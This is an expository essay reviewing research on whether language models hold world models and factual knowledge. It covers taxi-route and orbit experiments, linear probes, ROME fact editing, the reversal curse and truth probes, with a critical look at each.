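Williams cites some evidence on the first point, an experiment by Merullo and colleagues in which a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a certain vector. The same vector often turned other countries into their capitals, although it had no effect in 37% of cases. The second point is harder to establish, because text statistics also mirror the world. If a model exploits a match between its states and the statistics of colour words, those states will also match the colours themselves, but only as a side effect.

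Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task were to name the capital, but right if its task were to predict what people write. For Williams, the task depends on what the model's training rewarded. Pre-training rewards likely continuations, which favours the view that the model represents text rather than the world. The best reply is that the task can change with further training. Developers usually then train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and Williams argues that this new feedback can justify a different description of what the model is doing. He considers it an open empirical possibility that even models trained only on text represent real things.

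The argument about training history belongs to teleosemantics, the family of theories in which a state's function determines what it represents, as in the earlier example of the frog that responds to flies. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, uses these theories to argue against claims about world models. It concludes that the internal states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing the beliefs people express in texts and ratings, rather than the facts. In the Kraków case, raters who hadn't heard the news would keep rewarding the answer "Warsaw".

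A defender of world models can use the same frog example in reply. Snapping was worthwhile for the frog's ancestors because there were real flies to catch. Similarly, a map of cities lowers a model's prediction error on new sentences because the cities really are where the map puts them and people write accordingly. The analogy is imperfect because a frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food, whereas pre-training never penalises a model for repeating a widespread mistake. But the objection also depends on how a model was trained. When the feedback comes from running a program or checking a proof, an answer that everyone believes can still be marked wrong. The conference paper also holds that a system may understand things about the world without having states directed at the world, so its conclusion is less dismissive of language models than it first sounds.

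Inferentialists, a group associated with the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, object to looking for a correspondence between a model's internal states and the world. They hold that a thought gets its content from its role in reasoning, that is, from what counts as a reason for it and what follows from it. On this view, one point lying below another in a vector space isn't enough to mean that Kraków is south of Warsaw. A system with that thought should also accept that Warsaw is north of Kraków, and give up both claims if it gives up one, but probes for coordinates don't test whether it does.

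The best reply is that such inferences need a mechanism. If a model draws the right conclusions about directions because its internal states are arranged like the cities, that correspondence explains the inferences, and changing one city's position in the activations should change many related answers. Inferentialism still leaves a difference between world and text. Sellars also counted the steps from perception into language and from language into action as part of what gives words their meaning, and a model trained only on text takes neither step.

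## Taxi routes and orbits: good predictions without a coherent model

A system that places Kraków south of Warsaw should give other answers consistent with that, and researchers can check this from the answers alone. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this kind of consistency with street directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a list containing the origin, the destination and a compass direction for every move. Transformers trained on these lists learned to predict the next direction without being given the map.

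One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to simulate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three seemed to have learned the layout of Manhattan's streets. Almost 100% of the moves they ranked first were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection from their activations with at least 91% accuracy. On new trips, the network trained on unaltered shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

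### One street with four junctions

Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model, because a system can often make one without tracking the current state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect Four board with 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

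Directions have the same problem. Suppose a two-way street runs from north to south through four junctions, A, B, C and D, and every ride starts at A. A program that always goes back the way it came will never make an illegal move after the first one. The table shows which moves the program accepts after each of three routes.

| Route so far | Ends at | Is "south, south" legal next? | Continuations the program accepts |
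|---|---|---|---|
| south | B | yes | north; north, south; and so on |
| south, south, north | B | yes | south; south, north; and so on |
| south, south | C | no | north; north, south; and so on |

The first two routes end at the same junction, so the same continuations are legal after both. The program accepts entirely different continuations after each, which is a failure of compression. The first and third routes end at different junctions, but the program accepts the same continuations after both, which is a failure of distinction. Checking only the next move can't distinguish B from C, since north and south are legal at both. They differ only at the second move, because "south, south" is legal from B but runs off the end of the street from C. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about simple machines, guarantees that any two distinct states can be separated by some sequence, but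 that sequence may be long.

To score a network, take two routes that end in different states. Let T contain the continuations that are legal only after the first route, each cut off at the move that makes the difference. Let M contain the continuations that the network accepts only after the first route, cut off in the same way. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. Then

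recall = the share of T that the network accepts only after the first route,

precision = the share of M that is really legal only after the first route.

In the taxi data, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. If both routes end in the same state, T is empty and anything in M is a mistake.

| Training routes | Same state treated alike (precision) | Different states told apart (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
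|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers created detours by replacing the network's chosen move with a random legal one. Replacing only 1% of moves reduced the first network's share of valid routes to 69%. The network trained on random walks handled detours much better, presumably because its training data included many more routes, but it still treated routes to the same state differently about half the time.

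Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by this third network's directions, using routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections. Their algorithm kept every intersection in its true place and added false streets only when a route required them. The map still had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that passed over other streets. Random errors would not explain this, because when the researchers corrupted correct directions at the same error rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one. This network copes well with detours, so a strange map doesn't always come with a collapse in performance under detours.

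The test separated two Othello networks that had looked alike on earlier measures. The one trained on random games scored well on both compression and distinction, while the one trained on tournament games scored badly on both and failed as soon as the researchers forced detours on it. The researchers also gave seating puzzles to language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, because it often gave different answers about what could follow two sets of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements.

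### Planets that follow no single law

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton explained the orbit with a law of force that also worked for problems unrelated to planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer on simulated positions from 10 million solar systems, and its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

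Their test, the inductive bias probe, doesn't read activations like the probes in earlier sections. It examines how a network generalises from very little data. On the street with four junctions, it would work like this. The researcher gives each junction a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes a copy of the network on a few labelled routes. The copy then guesses the labels of other routes, and the researcher repeats everything with new random labels. If the network organises routes by junction, two routes to B should get the same guess every time, while routes to B and C should often get different ones. In symbols, the two scores are

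R = P(same guess | same state),

D = 1 − P(same guess | different states).

For planets, the state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are quantities computed from it. Across 100 such datasets, the fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

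F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, among them F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simple method that received the true state led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible. The strange formulas shouldn't be taken for laws that the network follows, since such a program returns some formula whatever it receives. They do show that the predicted forces had no simple, stable relation to mass and distance.

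A smaller experiment used three general models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's 450 positions and 10 force values, and had to fill in the remaining force values without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems and used models from the first half of 2025, so it is weak evidence about current systems. The models could no doubt have stated Newton's law, so the result is a small example of knowing a formula without recognising where it applies.

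For Othello, networks that had learned to predict moves also scored poorly on the inductive bias probe. They tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. But in separate tasks, a transformer trained on moves learned to identify which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. Learning to predict moves had evidently given it a good deal of information about the board, even if 100 labelled examples weren't enough to reveal it.

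### A different model of the orbits

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how the earlier study represented positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Such imprecise positions make it hard for a network to learn a force that depends on distance.

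Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks plain numbers, with some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives the next position as approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. The acceleration a is the force divided by the planet's mass, so two past positions are enough if the network computes the force. In networks given two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. In networks given 100 positions, they recovered the force less well (about 0.9), but recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The networks given 100 positions apparently continued a curve, as Kepler did, and their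 predictions were more accurate.

A network that fits ellipses has a compact and coherent model of orbits, though not Newton's. The inductive bias probe compares a network with one world model chosen in advance, so a network that fails it may still have a different model. However, the new networks faced an easier test than those in the original study, where masses varied. Every sun in the new data pulled equally hard, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The evidence also comes only from linear probes. Nobody fine-tuned these networks on forces to see whether they would generalise as Newton's law requires.

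### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) replied in *World Modeling in Transformers* by examining the activations of the same network that had produced the impossible map, the one trained on random walks. For 99.6% of the intersections they could test, they identified the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the network's record of the position, as Li and colleagues had flipped discs in Othello-GPT. They chose pairs of intersections that were one move from the destination but required different moves, and changed the record from one intersection to the other. In 93% of 200 trials, the network's next move was right for the new position. The network never made that move without the edit, and made it in 8% of trials when the edit used random intersection directions.

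The network records streets as well. When the researchers wrote an intersection into the activations and supplied a move, the correct next intersection gained more activity than any other for 77% of the streets they tested. A separate part of the activations indicates the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the moves stayed legal, but the taxi had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

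Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network drives badly despite having such a map because it packs the map so tightly. More than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activations, so their directions overlap, and recording one intersection weakly activates others. The right intersection's signal is usually far stronger, but it fades when the taxi is still far from its destination after many moves, and a wrong intersection's signal can then exceed it. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions, but others send the taxi down a street that doesn't exist. Cases where the taxi was still far from its destination after many moves made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the data in the test behind the reconstructed map.

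Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, the network had recorded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. Its mistakes came later, during the long continuations that the test requires. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

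If a weak record of position caused the failures, strengthening it should help. Adding the correct position after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate on hard detours from 63% to 72%. This supports the explanation, but both results are still well short of perfect. The defence also covers only one of the three networks. In the network trained on shortest routes, the researchers could reliably read just 12.7% of intersections and recovered fewer than a quarter of the streets. The earlier probe's 91% may look better because it counted steps of rides, which gives busy intersections more weight. For this network, tests of both behaviour and internal states indicate that the map is poor.

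### Passing one test and failing the other

The random-walk network meets much of the definition of a world model based on internal states, because it has a readable record of its position and uses it. It fails a strict test of behaviour because it sometimes loses that record. Conversely, a table of the legal continuations of every route up to some fixed length on the street with four junctions would score perfectly on compression and distinction without containing a separate record of the junction, like the lookup table for tic-tac-toe mentioned earlier.

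The two kinds of test suit different purposes. Someone who wants to rely on the directions needs the test of behaviour, because a network with an accurate internal map can still send a taxi down a street that doesn't exist. To repair the network, an engineer needs to know whether the fault lies in its map, its estimate of position or its choice of route. Behaviour alone may not show which, because different faults can produce the same wrong turn.

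Changes in training can narrow the gap. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. They also trained some of the transformers to predict their own next internal state from the current state and the next move. On their version of the tests, which isn't directly comparable with the original, a transformer without this additional objective scored 0.65 for compression and completed 85% of rides with frequent detours. Adding the objective raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%.

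Training a network to predict further ahead can also teach it false connections. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny model on two separate routes that ended at the same place. When trained to predict two steps ahead, the model strengthened a link from the start of one route to the middle of the other, although the data contained no such connection. They reduced this problem by also training the model to match the internal states along the real route.

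### Worlds that exist only in a prompt

The taxi and orbit networks each learned one kind of world in training. A language model may also have to work out a new one from its prompt, such as the structure of an unfamiliar program. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed language models the words in the order that a random walk across the grid visited them. After enough words, the models' activations mirrored the grid, with neighbouring words closer together. The models then saw word pairs that followed a rule, such as "go two squares down", and had to apply the rule to a new word.

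Open-weight models reached only about 40% accuracy in the better cases. They usually did much better when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations "inert", meaning a researcher can read them but the model doesn't use them for the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out intermediate steps, had some success when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. These models are now more than a year old.

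In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found a way to get models to make more use of such representations. Their prompts used the names of fruits on a grid. Before the real question, they added up to 32 solved examples with the same fruits in different places, so the model couldn't just copy an answer. Accuracy rose in all the models they tested, but a probe identified neighbouring fruits about equally well with and without the examples. The models had already constructed a representation of the grid, and the examples helped them use it.

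An intervention by Matsutani and colleagues supports this reading. They erased the part of the activations that encoded the grid and compared the damage with that from erasing an unrelated part of the same size. The difference in damage was larger when the prompt contained solved examples. The examples also moved the encoding of the grid to a different part of the activations, where a probe trained on prompts without examples read it poorly. The researchers describe the increased use of the grid as partial and note that some of the improvement came from shortcuts, such as ruling out candidate answers. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the grid was usable from the start, and the examples brought it closer to being used.

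### Three things called a world model

Different fields adopted different parts of Craik's idea of a small-scale model, and "world model" now has at least three meanings.

The first kind of world model is a state map, a record of the current state of things. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define the term this way, and Matsutani and colleagues follow them. The second is a causal model, which can be used to predict what would happen if something were different. Liu and colleagues say a world model should contain the mechanism that produces the data, and that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient. The third is a learned simulator like the one Ha and Schmidhuber built.

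The taxi network trained on random walks has a good state map. It can also answer some "what if" questions, since writing in an intersection and a move usually activates the right next intersection. But a driver with a causal model of Manhattan could also work out what to do if the city closed a bridge. Detours don't test this ability, because they force a turn but leave the streets unchanged.

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models, mainly has the second and third meanings in mind. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a world model as a component that predicts the results of imagined actions so that another component can choose among them. The predictions should be abstract and leave out unpredictable detail. Finding a game board or a map of cities with a probe doesn't show that a language model can do this. LeCun can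 therefore accept the probing results and still deny that language models have a world model.

Melanie Mitchell's doubts are more about abstraction. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that good performance isn't enough to show that something new has emerged in a network. The network should also have formed simpler internal descriptions that leave out irrelevant detail and help it solve other problems. Their example is the inverse-square law, which physicists carried over from gravity to electricity and sound. A calculator is highly capable without forming any such descriptions. In their view, language models had at best shown new capabilities, and intelligence that does "more with less" remained unproven.

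The orbit experiments test Mitchell's standard more directly than the taxi experiments do, because one short law covers every solar system. The network in the 2025 study didn't learn that law. Manhattan has no comparable law, so even a perfect driver has to remember a long list of streets. Researchers who report a world model in Othello-GPT or the taxi network are right about the state map, but Mitchell can still ask whether either network has anything more general than many local facts and rules.

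Learned simulators are well established in their own field. Teoh and colleagues point to MuZero, which reached superhuman performance in board and video games, to the Dreamer series for learning to act, and to Genie for interactive video. All predict the next internal state from the current one and an action. The same idea has brought smaller gains in language models so far. When Teoh and colleagues added it to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, although the model could then generate text up to 3.3 times as fast.

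## Facts located and edited in a model's weights

Language models can answer questions about many facts. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, asked whether a model could replace a knowledge base, which is a large collection of separate facts. The knowledge bases they considered store facts as triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), which a user queries by leaving one place open, as in (Dante, born-in, X). The researchers turned this query into a sentence with a gap, "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing the fact if it filled the gap correctly.

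The comparison suggests that a language model stores each fact in a separate entry, as MYCIN's knowledge base stored its rules, so that someone can look up or correct one entry without changing the others. Nobody designed language models to work this way, so researchers had to find out whether anything in the weights behaves like an entry.

### Testing facts with gaps

The strongest model in the 2019 study was the larger version of BERT, a Google model that learns by predicting missing words in a text. On facts from the public database Wikidata, its top answer was right 32.3% of the time. A conventional program that extracts facts from text scored 33.8%, although the researchers had given it sentences stating the facts and generous help with matching names. But a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22%. BERT did best, at 74.5%, on relations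 with a single answer in each direction, such as capitals. On another set of facts, it got only 1.4% of birth dates right.

Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned only which names occur together, without understanding the sentences it learned from. They also regarded their scores as a lower bound, because different wording might have drawn out more facts. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) inserted negations into the same questions or put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy dropped sharply in both cases, whereas a misleading word in front of a question would not change an entry in a database.

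BERT is a small, old model, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that a correct answer to one sentence is a poor definition of knowledge, because the same model may fail when one word of the sentence changes.

### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward parts contain about two thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading them as a kind of memory. Leaving out a constant, the output for a token's vector x is

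FF(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = max(0, x · kᵢ).

Each kᵢ is a key, a list of weights that responds to some pattern in the text so far. The better x matches the key, the larger mᵢ is, and the more of the corresponding value vᵢ the layer adds to its output. In the paper's illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and its value makes "while" a likely next word.

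To test this reading, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every key's passages. In the lower layers, the passages often ended with the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

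The values fitted the picture less well. In the upper layers, a value's top-scoring word matched the next word in the text that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5% of cases. That is thousands of times better than chance, but it leaves most pairs unexplained. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any single value. The layer's output is a blend of many values, unlike a database query that returns one record.

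Researchers still describe parts of a model as key-value memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with the features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break activations into readable parts. But a key for television shows does not by itself encode a fact.

### Tracing the Space Needle to Seattle

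Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for individual facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
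3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation vector, at a chosen token and layer, and let the model continue.

The effect of that vector is

P(Seattle, with noise and the vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. The feed-forward parts accounted for most of the effect at that token, with a peak of 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention.

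Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts of the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

### Moving it to Paris

If a middle layer retrieves the fact, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues treated the second weight matrix of one feed-forward part, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), can edit W so that the model's output places the Space Needle in Paris.

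It first needs a key for the Space Needle, k\*. The researchers put "Space Needle" after 50 short random openings and average the activations that reach W at the last token of the name. Next, they search for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the tower does not turn into something else. Finally, they replace W with

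Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C describes how keys usually vary, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output becomes

Ŵk = Wk + (v\* − Wk\*) · ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

so other subjects receive a share of the correction that depends on how much their keys overlap with the Space Needle's.

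As an example with invented numbers, let C be the identity matrix, so that it has no effect, and let k\* be (1, 0). The layer's output for the Space Needle is (1, 0), where the first number favours Seattle and the second favours Paris. If v\* is (0, 1), the correction is (−1, 1). A subject with the key (0, 1) has no overlap with k\*, so its output stays the same. A subject with the key (0.2, 1) receives a fifth of the correction, (−0.2, 0.2), so its output moves slightly towards Paris.

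Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false facts. After the edit, the new answer was more likely than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before editing. After ordinary fine-tuning, this figure was only 40.4%.

The edits also changed free text. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy. The new field affected other sentences about Curie, but the model generated details that the edit had not supplied.

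### Tracing does not show where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME overwrites a fact in the place where tracing found it. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. If it does, an edit should work best in the layers where the trace for that fact is strongest.

They found that edits did not work better where the trace was stronger. At layer 6, the usual place for editing this model, the correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8%. Edits worked almost perfectly in every layer they tested except the last, including layers where tracing had found little. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and other variations,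 but the trace never explained more than about three additional percentage points of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits how a transformer works, because each layer adds its output to a running total for the token. Changing any number in a sum can correct the total, even if that number was not the source of the error.

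The result doesn't refute Meng and colleagues' account of recall, because they had conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. But a successful edit shows only that changing a layer's weights can alter the answer, not that the layer held the original fact. Tracing instead identifies which activations carry information about the answer during a run.

### Neurons for facts and neurons for plurals

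Dai and colleagues claimed more specifically in 2022 that a fact can be traced to between two and five "knowledge neurons". Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which is not plural but tends to come before plural nouns. Suppressing these neurons changed the model's choice between right and wrong forms in at most 5.2% of cases. An evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite found that editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and the data.

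ROME changes answers far more reliably, so Niu and colleagues tested whether its edits carry over to related prompts. When they edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that the feed-forward weights contain "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

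The neurons for grammar are weak support for this conclusion, since people also speak of knowing a language's grammar. The failed edits are better evidence, although one test was too strict. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, Niu and colleagues expected "Rome is the capital of" to produce "Canada", but "Italy" was still a true answer. The model failed more clearly when it handled a toothache and tooth pain as unrelated complaints.

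### Consequences and reversed questions

Changing one fact usually means that others have to change too. If Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of 5,000 edits to check whether edited models get such consequences right. For example, after an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also say that Prince is the brother's sibling. It should name the same brother when asked about the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Its answers about who Prince's mother is, and whether Tyka is his sister, should not change.

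The editing methods usually changed the fact itself but did poorly on most tests of its consequences. Larger models did better. Putting the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights gave the best results, though they were still far from perfect. Models could therefore draw some consequences from a fact in the prompt that they failed to draw when the fact was edited into their weights.

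An ordinary database would fail many of these tests as well. If someone changed only Messi's club, his country of residence would stay the same until somebody updated it or a separate program worked it out. Shakey's planner avoided some such errors by storing derived statements with the statements they depended on. The missing consequences are therefore mainly an argument against using the word "knowledge", because we expect people who know something to see at least its obvious implications.

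The comparison with a database is weaker for reversed questions. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers fine-tuned models on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they then gave the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than random words. A database user could look up the same fact by either the name or the description.

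In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text, because most facts are rare. They reduced it by also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained with a different objective, answered about 80% of reversed questions, while Llama answered none. Recall in only one direction therefore results from how most language models are trained, and other training methods can change it.

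### What newer editing methods have fixed

Updating the consequences of an edited fact was still a problem when *ChainEdit* (2025) described logical implications as the most difficult kind of ripple effect. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examines questions that combine two facts, such as who leads the country where a person is a citizen. Edits can fail on these questions because of the order in which the model retrieves the facts. If it retrieves the person's citizenship in a later layer than facts about countries, the citizenship comes too late to be used to look up the leader. Writing the new fact into several layers raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it, but made the edits less specific and the text less natural. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found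 that new information carried over to related questions better when researchers presented it in background stories than as isolated facts.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models with seven to eight billion weights on new facts. The models could then repeat those facts 97% to 100% of the time. Some questions required combining a new fact with a second one, and the models knew most of these second facts too. But they answered only about 30% of these questions correctly when they couldn't write out any steps. A model that had learned of someone's new Japanese citizenship, when asked who leads that person's country, might name the leader of the old country or just answer "Japan".

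To answer such a question, the later layers need a record of the country at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". Shi found that fine-tuning hardly changed this record. In Qwen2.5, the record was closer to the new answer than to the old one for 23% of the questions before the edit and 38% after it. Replacing only this record with the model's own activations for the right country raised accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions from between 21% and 28% to about 54%. With activations for the wrong country, accuracy was at most 20%. The models could therefore carry out the second step, but fine-tuning had not put the new country in the record that step uses.

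Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training objective:

L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

Here h is the vector at the end of the phrase about citizenship, and e is the vector that the original model computes for "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". Reducing L makes the vector that later layers receive for the phrase more like one for a mention of Japan. Another term keeps the vectors for other people's citizenship from changing. The table compares LEGIBLE with plain fine-tuning and with CaKE, which adds practice questions written by another language model.

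| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining two facts, original knowledge | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Combining two facts, after fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Combining two facts, after CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Combining two facts, after LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |
| Similar facts still correct, after fine-tuning | 42% | 26% | 33% |
| Similar facts still correct, after LEGIBLE | 66% | 46% | 62% |

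LEGIBLE made new facts easier to combine than those the models had learned in their original training, so this failure is not built into neural networks. But a third to a half of the models' previously correct answers about other subjects of the same relation were wrong after the edit (last row). Correcting one fact in a model without disturbing others, which is routine in a database, remains difficult. The first row also matters for the idea that models store facts, because they could combine facts learned in the ordinary way only about half the time.

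### Does a model know when a sentence is false?

Researchers also use "know" to describe how a model might keep track of whether a sentence is true, regardless of what the model outputs. Azaria and Mitchell titled a 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. As Yetman recounts, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a Llama model's activations as it processed true and false statements from that study. The probes classified between 72% and 97% of the statements correctly, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance.

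A probe could score below chance on negated sentences by ignoring the word "not". If it responded only to whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, it would give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same label, and one of the labels would be wrong. If it were right about 90% of the plain statements, it would be right about only 10% of their negations. The probes also did badly after training on all the plain versions along with other negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general.

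Yetman accepts the concern but argues that probes are still useful. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, even if only through something correlated with it. Similarly, cells in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain uses these responses as evidence about objects. Yetman adds that, as with any other representation, it also matters whether the system uses the information.

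This supports using the probe as a source of evidence, but not the claim that the model knows which sentences are false. The correlation fails on sentences containing "not", which anyone who knew whether Paris is in France could handle. The 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-9B described earlier partly supports the claim that the model uses what a truth probe reads, since removing some of the features the probe read changed the model's answers. But the probe's accuracy doesn't show which features those are. Saying that the model is "lying" is a stronger claim still, since lying requires the model to assert something contrary to what it knows, and in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests the researchers supplied the statements.

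### Instrumental knowledge and its critics

Yildirim and Paul proposed a weaker sense of "knowledge" in 2024. They say language models have "instrumental knowledge", gained by using next-word prediction as an instrument. They contrast this with people's worldly knowledge, which draws on structured models of the world, but allow that a language model might recover some worldly knowledge too.

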